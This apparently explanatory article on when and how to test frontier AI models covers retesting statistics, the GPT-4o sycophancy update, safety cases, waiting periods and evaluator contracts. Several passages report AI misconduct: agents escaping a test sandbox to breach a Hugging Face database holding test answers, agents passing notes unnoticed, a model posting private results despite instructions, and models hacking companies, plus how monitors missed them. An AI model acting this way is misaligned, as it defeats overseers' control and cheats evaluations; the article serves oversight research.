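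The schedule has to include time for these steps. In the invented release from the first section, the evaluator delivers its results on Friday 12 June, and the launch is planned for Wednesday 17 June. Suppose the results lead to a fix, and the new version is ready on the morning of Monday 15 June. A two-day comparison would finish on Tuesday evening, so the launch could still go ahead on time if the results were reassuring. If they triggered a repeat of the full ten-day test, starting on Wednesday, the new results would arrive on 30 June. With the launch one day away, staff would be tempted to call the difference small, so they need to set the trigger for a repeat beforehand.

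### How a small set can miss a real change

In the sample system card entry for the same invented release, the evaluator repeated 40 of its 200 tasks on the final version. Suppose they are hacking tasks and each version attempts each task once. The early checkpoint solves 8 (20%) and the launch candidate solves 12 (30%). If *p* and *q* are the two success rates and each version has *n* runs, the 95% confidence interval for the change is approximately

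(*q* − *p*) ± 1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *q*(1 − *q*)/*n*].

With 40 runs, the change is 10 percentage points, plus or minus 19. The table shows how the interval narrows with more runs if the success rates stay the same.

| Runs on each version | Early checkpoint | Launch candidate | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8 solved | 12 solved | −9 to +29 points |
| 200 | 40 solved | 60 solved | +2 to +18 points |
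| 320 | 64 solved | 96 solved | +3 to +17 points |

With 40 runs, the model may have become slightly worse at hacking or more than twice as good. An evaluator might report "no statistically significant difference", which a hurried reader might take to mean that nothing had changed. If the true rates are 20% and 30%, 40 runs per version will detect the change only about 18% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 290 runs per version.

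Developers should therefore retest fully unless the confidence interval for the change in success rate rules out an increase of, say, 10 points. If they retested only after finding a significant difference, a test with too few runs would almost always allow the launch. With 40 runs per version, even identical scores of 8 out of 40 give an interval of −17.5 to +17.5 points, so a full retest is needed. With 320 runs per version and success rates of 20% and 22%, the interval is about −4 to +8, and the old results can stand. Rates of 20% and 30% with the same number of runs would lead to a full retest.

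Eight attempts at each of 40 tasks make 320 runs per version. At the 2 million tokens per run and 1 million tokens per minute assumed in the previous section, running both versions takes at most 21 hours. But those runs cover only 40 tasks, and OpenAI notes in the GPT-4.5 card that its method of calculating confidence intervals resamples attempts and does not capture all the variation between problems. The intervals can therefore be too narrow on very small sets of tasks, especially when a model almost always passes or almost always fails. Apollo's comparison of the two Opus 4 versions pooled many runs from only seven tasks, so its intervals may also overstate how well the result would hold on other tasks.

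Comparing the versions task by task usually narrows the interval, because both are tested on the same mix of easy and hard tasks. It won't help detect a rare new behaviour. If the launch candidate now misbehaves in one run out of a hundred, 40 runs have a 33% chance of showing it at least once, and 320 independent runs have a 96% chance.

### Updates after release

The same problems arise when a developer updates a model that is already public. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's users at the time at 500 million a week.

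OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. For each update, engineers usually test many small training changes separately, combine them and evaluate the resulting model. This time, each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

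The combined model then went through OpenAI's usual review. Its scores on standard question sets generally looked good, and a small group of users liked it in a trial. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly identified sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company decided that the positive response from users outweighed the testers' unease, and later said this was "the wrong call".

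Rerunning a fixed set of tasks would not have caught the problem unless the set tested for sycophancy. The expert testers came closest to finding it, because they could notice things nobody had thought to measure. A retesting plan should therefore leave time for people to use the new version freely, and someone must have the authority to delay the release because of what they find.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm without altering the weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A developer that has published a model's weights for anyone to download can't recall them, so it has more reason to retest before an update.

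OpenAI then committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it can't measure them precisely and user trials look good. Until then, its blocking tests had focused on harm by malicious users, and it had used tests of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes invite volunteers to try a model early, and announce even subtle updates with their known limitations.

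These changes address the causes OpenAI identified, but they leave open how strong a tester's concern must be to stop a launch, and they give outside evaluators no role. Charnock and colleagues suggest that minor updates may need only basic outside access, in which evaluators send prompts and read replies with little other information. That is reasonable for dangerous capabilities if little has changed, but OpenAI had expected the April update to be fairly subtle and later concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. The developer should base the amount of retesting on the training changes and the comparison between versions, not on how minor the update is supposed to be.

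Anthropic tested more broadly when it updated Opus 4 to Opus 4.1 in August 2025. Its *System Card Addendum* (2025) covers harmful and harmless requests, child safety, political and discriminatory bias, malicious coding, attacks hidden in material the model reads, automated alignment audits, reward hacking and the dangerous-capability tests in Anthropic's safety framework. Unlike the original Opus 4 card, it has no separate sections on ambiguous requests or long conversations. For an update like OpenAI's, long conversations would be among the first things to retest, because an overly agreeable model can do more harm over a long conversation than in a single reply.

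## Testing during training and before internal use

Tests of a launch candidate protect people only from harm that starts with the launch. By then the developer has trained the model, run many tests on it and often used it for real work inside the company, and a model can do damage at any of these stages.

### The case for testing earlier

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares the usual practice of testing models before public release to crash-testing cars or checking toys for choking hazards. Such tests suit products that mainly endanger their buyers. They would also suit AI if most of the risk came from malicious customers or mass adoption, but METR described three risks that don't depend on customers. Thieves could steal the model's weights, employees could secretly misuse the model, and the model itself could pursue unintended goals, for example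 by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company. The model could begin pursuing such goals during training.

Early testing helps most with unintended goals, because the developer can still change the training, but it does little to prevent theft. METR points out that a trained model can be stolen even if the company stops working on it. The company therefore needs good security before training starts, which means predicting what the model will be able to do. METR asked developers to make these predictions and to avoid building models that their safeguards couldn't handle. At a minimum, it wanted them to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.

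Internal use has since become much heavier. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that the share of OpenAI's computing power used to write internal AI code grew a hundredfold in six months. A misaligned model doing that work could hide inconvenient results or steer researchers towards dead ends. It could also affect the safety tests. Anthropic's staff used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it, so a developer that postpones testing until after internal deployment may rely on tools the model helped to write.

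Apollo Research wants outsiders to assess the training run as well as the model it produces. Testing the final checkpoint can show that a model deceives people, but the training records may show which rewards taught it to. Apollo accepts that developers know their own runs far better than any outsider could, but argues that studying how scheming emerges takes different skills from building models. An outside group could pool those skills and use them at several companies. It could also examine confidential material and publish only its conclusion. Apollo adds that this works only if outside assessments become normal practice, because one cooperative developer would not give the group enough work to justify its effort.

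Early testing also shortens the delay before launch. In the 20-day plan for a hypothetical evaluation, setup, trial runs and elicitation took the first ten days. If the evaluator does that work on an early checkpoint, it needs the launch candidate for only about ten days, plus perhaps a day to check that the scaffold still suits the model, which cuts the delay roughly in half.

### The Hugging Face incident

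In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails and a more capable unreleased model. According to Transformer, the models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into a Hugging Face database that held the answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

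In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reported for Fortune that OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off for the test and that its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. The agents had also been passing notes to one another for months beforehand, which someone reading transcripts earlier might have noticed.

Testing the final model could not have prevented the break-in. The unreleased model had no final version yet, and METR had already tested the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol. But a launch test checks whether the public can safely use a model with its protections on, and the model in the break-in was running without them in a setting no customer would have. At best, OpenAI might have learned from a launch test that Sol was inclined to cheat.

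The incident also complicates the case for early testing, because the harm occurred during a capability test. A helpful-only model with hacking tools is more dangerous than the version the public gets, and running the test a month sooner would only have created the danger a month sooner. Before running such a test, the developer has to check that the test environment can contain the model and that staff will notice if it doesn't.

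Better monitoring would probably have helped. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox. That was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Under a rule OpenAI announced in August, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that such an alert is false.

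OpenAI already knew what had happened when it expanded the monitoring system, so success in a replay is weak evidence that the system would catch something new. An incident in September was a fairer test. A model in training got onto the live internet through a configuration error, the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Containment had failed again, but this time staff could investigate during the run. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report.

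Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. Its Claude models hacked three companies during tests, and Anthropic said the models had been running without the monitoring and classifiers it uses on public versions. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters that models inside AI companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". He thought weak internal safeguards may have contributed to some of the recent incidents, though he didn't say which.

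In a milder case, an unreleased OpenAI model broke an ordinary instruction to keep its benchmark results private and posted them publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. OpenAI withdrew the model, recorded its misbehaviour, improved the safeguards and returned the model to internal use. Withdrawing a model is much easier while only employees depend on it, which is a good reason to find such faults before launch. The public learned of the incident at least ten weeks after it happened.

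### OpenAI's reviews before each stage

In November 2026 OpenAI described a process that divides a model's life into three stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model needs a safety review to move to the next stage, and that OpenAI evaluates both the model and its safeguards at each stage.

| Stage | Where the model works | What OpenAI relies on most |
|---|---|---|
| Research | In sandboxes, with no live internet access during frontier training | Containment and monitoring |
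| Internal deployment | On employees' practical work, with access to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal systems | Alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring |
| External deployment | With people and organisations outside the company | Alignment and system-level controls |

During research, OpenAI assumes it can't yet trust the model's alignment, so it has teams of its strongest models keep trying to break out of the research environment to find weaknesses before a model in training does. It also measures monitorability, meaning how reliably monitors can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats silently. If a new checkpoint is harder to monitor than earlier ones, OpenAI has a reason to delay the next stage even if the model has done nothing wrong.

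During internal deployment, a failed sandbox matters less because the model is meant to have access to company systems. The review before internal deployment is therefore the more important of the two that follow training, at least for harm inside the company. OpenAI writes that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This wording doesn't guarantee that anyone outside the teams concerned will examine a particular model.

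OpenAI had published guidelines for an even earlier check on 29 September. Before a frontier reinforcement learning run begins, the team should submit a safety case, a written argument with evidence that the run is acceptably safe. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three parts to the argument:

1. Training should not teach the model to misbehave. Staff clean the training data, penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, and track how often the model recognises tests. If recognition passes a set threshold, that blocks further progress.
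2. If the model misbehaves anyway, the sandbox should contain it. Staff attack the sandbox with checkpoints from frontier runs, and with every service the model could touch in mind.
3. If the sandbox fails, monitoring should catch the model in time. Live alerts go to a person on call, and the system can pause the run automatically. Transcripts go into storage that nobody can alter, so investigators can trust them later.

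Several senior managers should review the safety case, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each should be able to veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that the managers responsible for the run should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. This is a sensible way to counter the pressure to start on time, since those managers would otherwise gain from speed and leave safety to someone else.

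The three parts cannot be assumed to fail independently. In July the containment and the monitoring failed together, and a model that is good at finding security flaws may also be good at avoiding notice. If each part failed one time in ten and the failures were independent, all three would fail together one time in a thousand, but the real rate could be far higher.

A safety case written before a run also has to rely on evidence from earlier models and smaller experiments, because the model that the run will produce doesn't exist yet. In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and used smaller-scale training and evaluations to gather evidence of alignment and check its safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Small runs can miss abilities that appear only at full scale, so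 the team needs to revisit the safety case at set points during the run, using results from the latest checkpoints.

OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so the reviews before internal and external deployment need separate evidence.

Outsiders are due to check some of this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in two assessments centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists four claims that Apollo Research will examine: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers, that strong tests don't elicit subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors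 could detect the reasoning behind it. Examining the second claim resembles a conventional pre-release test, but the other three require training records and logs of internal use, which more time with a finished model couldn't replace.

### When safety frameworks call for a test

A review before each stage ties testing to decisions, but a stage can last for months, so a framework also needs a rule for when to test within it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the timing and frequency of evaluations among the elements that such policies share. The policies have used several kinds of trigger for testing.

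Some developers have tied testing to growth in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase. Both companies have since revised those documents, but this method can generally leave much of a training run untested. In a 100-day run that uses computing power at a steady rate, a developer that tests on day 25 would not reach another fourfold increase until day 100, so three-quarters of the run would pass without a test. Under a sixfold rule, a developer that tests on day 17 could wait until the run is over to test again.

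Scheduled assessments fill some of these gaps. The same Anthropic policy required one after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements, and Google DeepMind aimed for one after every three months of fine-tuning progress. At the pace of its Opus 4.5 and 4.6 releases, Anthropic could launch two models between six-monthly assessments. It would still test each model before launch, but too late to cover internal use.

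Testing at milestones adapts better to uneven progress. The AISI suggests running general benchmarks during training and testing more thoroughly when a model beats the previous best. This is a good rule for a developer with few staff, because benchmarks take little work to run and the more thorough tests are reserved for the checkpoints most likely to be dangerous. The rule would miss a model that gains one dangerous skill while its general scores stay flat.

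OpenAI proposed another milestone on 30 November, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are good enough before building systems beyond a given threshold. The first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model, and they would measure progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next token of a text. If the model gave the correct tokens probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

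exp[−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*].

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Staff can calculate perplexity for any pre-training checkpoint without giving the model tools or letting it act, so the measurement carries none of the danger of a hacking test. To compare results, the companies would have to use the same hidden texts and allow for differences in how their models split text into tokens. Perplexity may also barely change during reinforcement learning, when a model can become much better at long tasks. It therefore needs to be used alongside other evaluations, as OpenAI proposes.

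Capability thresholds can also determine when safeguards are required. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model at the High level, and during development as well for one at the Critical level. The stricter requirement depends on early testing, because nobody knows it applies until a test shows that it does. OpenAI concluded only on 7 August that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities.

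Some policies don't commit to any testing interval. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", which a company could satisfy with a single test. Vague commitments are common. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from high-risk industries in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, and the median score was 18%. Most of the companies used phrases such as "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. The scores measure what companies promise in writing, and a company may test more often than its framework requires. But if the framework sets no schedule, outsiders can't tell whether the company has missed a test.

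A workable rule would be for the developer to run a short, low-risk set of tests every two weeks during training, run the full set when a checkpoint sets a new record or computing power has doubled, and always test before internal deployment. The two-week interval and the doubling threshold are judgement calls, and the developer should reduce both if scores jump between tests.

### Waiting before internal use

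If only the public launch has to wait, the company can use its new model for months while nobody else can. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues against delaying a public release unless the company also delays development and internal deployment. Concern about this exclusive use is reasonable, particularly if staff use the model to build a stronger one before anyone has finished testing the first.

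Anthropic has begun waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic alone decides what counts as safety work, and compares the wait to a written rule that an AI coding agent can ignore. It also objects that only Anthropic's documents show the planned and new dates for the company's next pre-training run, which was delayed by six weeks.

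Anna Wang's proposal of November 2026 is broader and easier to check. A developer would file a checkpoint's fingerprint with an auditor, and staff could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing for a set period. Wang suggests 10 days at first and perhaps 90 later. The fingerprint works like the hash used to identify a version for retesting, and it reveals nothing about what the model can do.

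| | 10-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Business days for testing, if the wait is in calendar days | 6–8 | About 64 |
| Age of the newest model staff can use, with weekly filing | 10–17 days | 90–97 days |
| A 73-day development cycle (the gap between Opus 4.5 and 4.6), if all work has to wait | 83 days | 163 days |

Ten days is enough for the five-day plan in the section on estimating time, but not for the 20-day plan. Ninety days would be enough to run the 20-day plan three times. With weekly filing, staff would still get a new model every week, but later than they do now.

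The last row is an upper limit, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during the wait. Waiting would set back a company most if its new models greatly speed up its research, but an untested model could also do the most damage there. OpenAI's recent stoppages give some idea of what a company can bear. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for deployment, and in September it stopped again for 11 days. It said that tighter security had caused significant costs and delays to research. A planned 10-day wait should be less disruptive than an unplanned stop of similar length.

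#### Which checkpoints would count

A training run regularly saves checkpoints, and most are never used for any work, so requiring a wait for each one would make little sense. Staff can also use a checkpoint without talking to it, for instance by having it write training data or grade another model's answers. The rule should therefore cover any checkpoint used outside the run that produced it, except to test its safety. OpenAI's training guidelines already call for a way to trace these further uses of a misaligned model, so the record-keeping is not far-fetched.

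The definition also has to account for small changes, since even compressing the weights would change the fingerprint and restart the waiting period. A short comparison like the one for retesting could determine whether the old date still applies.

#### How companies could work around it

If every filing brings a compulsory test, a developer can save money by filing fewer checkpoints. If it filed monthly instead of weekly, under a 10-day wait, staff would use versions up to 40 days old, and each newly filed model would contain about four times as much further training. Larger jumps are harder to test and more likely to include a surprise. If filing requires no test, the developer has the opposite incentive and can file every checkpoint to start as many waiting periods as possible. The auditor will then have a long list of fingerprints of models that nobody examined.

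The proposal would work better with a second condition, that the wait not end until the auditor has seen results from an agreed set of tests. The developer could then file often, run a short set of tests on most checkpoints, and save the full set for large changes.

The auditor would also need logs of which models are running, because a filed fingerprint proves only that the weights existed by a certain date, not that they went unused for the next ten days.

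#### Emergencies and safety testing

A strict waiting period could keep a faulty model in use. If staff discover that the current internal model is leaking data, they shouldn't have to keep using it for ten days while the repaired version waits. Usually they can return to an older checkpoint that has already completed the waiting period, which needs no exception. An exception makes sense when no safe older version exists, or when defenders need a new model against an attack in progress. A rival's launch should not qualify, because that would make the rule worthless. The developer should report each exception to the auditor the same day, and the auditor should publish how many each company used.

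The larger gap is that Wang's proposal lets safety testing begin immediately. The July break-in happened during an evaluation, so a company following the waiting rule could have had the same incident on the first day. The proposal limits what an untested model can do to the company's research and systems, but relies on containment and monitoring to manage the danger of testing it.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project would consider any of these waits too short. His response to Amodei, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down and probably an international agreement. A ten-day wait is still worth having because it can give testers time to find a fault before the model starts writing the company's code, even though researchers can't solve alignment in that time.

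### What still has to wait for the launch candidate

METR called tests before public release probably necessary and agreed that they can prevent many harms, such as customers using a model for cybercrime. Internal use is a poor substitute for these tests because employees mostly try to get work done, while some members of the public will spend weeks looking for a jailbreak.

Safeguard tests also have to wait, because the developer may not finish the safeguards until shortly before launch. Reassuring results from earlier checkpoints need to be checked again on the final version.

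A model's behavior depends on its setting as well as its weights. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluations at Stanford, told NPR that results become more variable as testers move from a single model to a whole system and then to several agents working together. A checkpoint that behaves well alone in a sandbox may behave differently once it works with a customer's tools, files and other agents. The developer should reserve part of the last weeks for testing the complete product, even when every earlier review has gone well.

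## Agreeing terms with outside evaluators

A developer that tests at several stages will need outside evaluators more than once, often at short notice. The two sides should settle terms before a checkpoint is ready, because negotiating after that uses up testing time.

The terms also affect how much of a testing window the evaluator can use. In the invented release from the first section, the window ran for ten business days, from 1 to 12 June. Suppose the evaluator can log in on the first day, but the developer takes two days to raise its usage quota. Two technical problems then stop work for a day each, and the developer wants to see the draft report two days before the deadline. That leaves four days for testing, although the system card could still describe a two-week test.

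### What to settle before the clock starts

| Term | What to agree | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | A number of business days, counted from the first successful run | A late checkpoint shortens the test |
| Depth of access | Which versions, with which safeguards off, and whether the evaluator sees the model's reasoning | The evaluator can't tell why the model failed |
| Company information | A setup guide, known faults and the developer's own results, all before day 1 | The evaluator spends days rediscovering what the developer knows |
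| Rate limits and computing costs | A quota reserved for the evaluator, and who pays for it | Other testers use up the quota |
| Schedule changes | Same-day notice, and a minimum number of days with the final version | The evaluator leaves important tests too late |
| Contact person | A named engineer, a deputy and a maximum reply time | One broken tool stops the work |
| Data retention | Who keeps the prompts and transcripts, for how long and for what use | Test questions leak, or the evaluator loses transcripts it hasn't read |
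| Payment | Funding that doesn't depend on the findings | The evaluator can afford only a small team, or worries about losing a customer |
| Publication | What the developer may remove, how quickly it must reply, and which facts it may never remove | Readers can't tell a thorough test from a hurried one |

If a contract gives access "until 12 June", the evaluator loses a day of testing for every day the checkpoint is late. The contract can instead guarantee ten business days from the first successful run, so that a late checkpoint moves the end date. Developers may resist this because it can delay the launch. A compromise is to set a minimum access period and let the evaluator withdraw or call its test incomplete if it gets less.

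Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access. At the first, the evaluator can send prompts and read replies, and gets minimal information about the model. At the second, the evaluator also gets a partial view of the model's workings and substantial information about it. At the third, the evaluator can examine the model's weights and internal activity, and gets comprehensive information about how the developer built it. Evaluators get more done each day when they have more access. For example, an evaluator that can read the model's reasoning may see at once that an agent failed because of a broken tool. But deeper access can take longer to arrange, since the developer may insist that evaluators work on its devices and premises.

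Few developers can support every evaluator at the deepest level, so it is sensible to offer the most access where outside assessment is most useful. The Frontier Model Forum considers it particularly valuable for models near or past a dangerous capability threshold, for new kinds of safeguards, and in specialised or classified fields where the developer lacks data or expertise.

Missing information can waste days on site. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, researchers from METR and Redwood Research went to OpenAI to investigate. Their planned two-day visit grew to six days over three visits, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent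 assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Agreeing on a list of records and delivering them before the first visit would have left more time for people to read them.

Runs over a shared connection can take up most of the testing window even if everyone keeps to the agreement. If four groups equally share the quota from the earlier estimate, one group's 1,600 runs can take almost nine of the twelve days from 1 to 12 June, even running around the clock. The evaluator would not have time to repeat them if something went wrong.

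Small schedule changes can also seriously disrupt an evaluation. Suppose that on 8 June the developer brings the launch forward and asks for results by 10 June instead of 12 June. The evaluator loses only two of its ten days, but the final version doesn't arrive until 9 June, so the evaluator's time with that version falls from four days to two. If it had known earlier, it could have finished its other work first.

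#### Prompts, transcripts and money

Developers worry about leaks, but Bucknall, Trager and Osborne point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) that evaluators also need to protect test sets they have withheld from developers. If a developer stores the prompts and later trains on them, the next model's scores will mean little and the evaluator will have to write new tasks. For this reason, the AI Security Institute has raised the idea of guarantees that developers won't log its tests.

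A complete ban on logging would be hard to defend after the Hugging Face incident, because developers need to notice when a model with hacking tools escapes from a test. A better term would let security staff monitor the test but bar anyone from training on the logs, and would set a date for deleting them. The evaluator should also be able to keep its transcripts after its access to the model ends. It could then use the last days of access for more runs and read some of the transcripts afterwards, provided it still delivers its findings before the launch decision.

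Payment affects an evaluator's independence and the size of its team. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is accepting no payment from OpenAI for its current assessment, but OpenAI will cover the computing costs and provide devices and a workspace, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. This is a good arrangement for an evaluator that can afford it. One without donors may have to charge, and a fee fixed in advance is then safer than one that depends on whether the developer likes the report.

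#### The right to say that time was short

A Reuters journalist saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the AI company's consent. Such clauses are normal in the technology industry, but an overly broad definition of confidential information could cover the dates of the test. The contract should list facts the evaluator can always publish, including its dates of access, the version it tested, the number of staff, the tests it dropped for lack of time and the requests the developer refused.

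Transluce has some of these rights. It will report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It will also document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum for minimum operating conditions. If evaluators generally used the same standard, readers could compare tests at different companies without piecing together the terms from scattered announcements.

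Evaluators have also asked for minimum conditions in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. It calls for independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. In October 2026 METR separately proposed private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or access limits. Neither side can enforce "timely" or "broad" until both agree on specific dates, quotas and lists of systems.

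The developer can fairly ask for some delay before the findings are published. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's September principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before the public learns of them. This makes sense for a working jailbreak or an unpatched security hole. The contract should set a maximum delay and apply it only to the public report, because the people deciding whether to launch need the findings immediately.

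### Why evaluators have little leverage

An evaluator can ask for all of these terms, but developers give outsiders access voluntarily and can refuse. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies gave METR some non-public access and computing credits during its early work with them, but METR had no formal arrangements or commitments on future access.

Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood Research said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents influenced their judgement when they drafted, edited and redacted their report on the Hugging Face incident. They changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually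 gave them. Readers can take this pressure into account because METR and Redwood disclosed it, but another evaluator in the same position might not.

Developers' efforts to protect trade secrets could make evaluators more dependent on them. One proposal would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. There are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world, so applying this rule to whole organisations would sharply reduce the number available for each release. An evaluator limited to one developer could also lose all its access if it lost that developer's goodwill. METR uses a less restrictive arrangement at Anthropic. Its embedded team works separately from the rest of METR, and even colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*,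 a French news report.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026 Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But sources told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as recently as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that its past evaluators had controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

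Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or details of the model's architecture. Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, but it says it will generally try to share them when the stakes are high enough.

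Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions within narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted text. In its earlier review of the sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, METR saw the unredacted text and assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria. Readers therefore didn't have to rely on Anthropic's judgement alone, though they still had to trust METR's.

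The company is developing three tiers of access, which NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes as follows.

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve it |
| Second | More company information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can publicly challenge |
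| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR is in the third tier. SecureBio is in the first and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights afterwards. Anthropic is also in the early stages of a partnership with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, on model evaluations and adversarial testing.

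These terms largely fulfil Amodei's September pledge for METR, but not yet for first-tier evaluators, because Anthropic can still block them from publishing. The company says it needs this right while new evaluators learn how its models work and the two sides build a relationship. That is reasonable for a first review, but the right should have an end date. Otherwise, Anthropic could keep an unwelcome critic in the first tier indefinitely.

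#### Can six people do it?

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that METR's team is large enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with risk reviews, training records and incident reports, and he wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable. John Strand, who owns another security firm, welcomed the agreement as exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

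A rough calculation supports Krell's concern. The gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 was about 52 business days, or 312 working days for six people. The 20-day plan for one set of capability tests needed four people, or 80 working days. Even if METR's team did nothing else, it could complete fewer than four evaluations of that size per release, and it also has to read internal records, study incidents and write reports.

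Six people inside the company can still do much more than two or three visitors with a week's access. They can also choose where to look, which matters more than covering everything. But their report should list the areas the team did not examine, so that readers don't take the omission as reassurance.

### OpenAI's first embedded assessments

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It is offering them some of the resources its own researchers use, such as checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment. Previously, OpenAI mostly let outside groups test early checkpoints with their own methods, an approach it called open-ended in *Strengthening safety with external testing*. The new agreements let assessors study narrower questions in more depth.

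| Assessor | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Apollo can speak only to employees OpenAI has approved |
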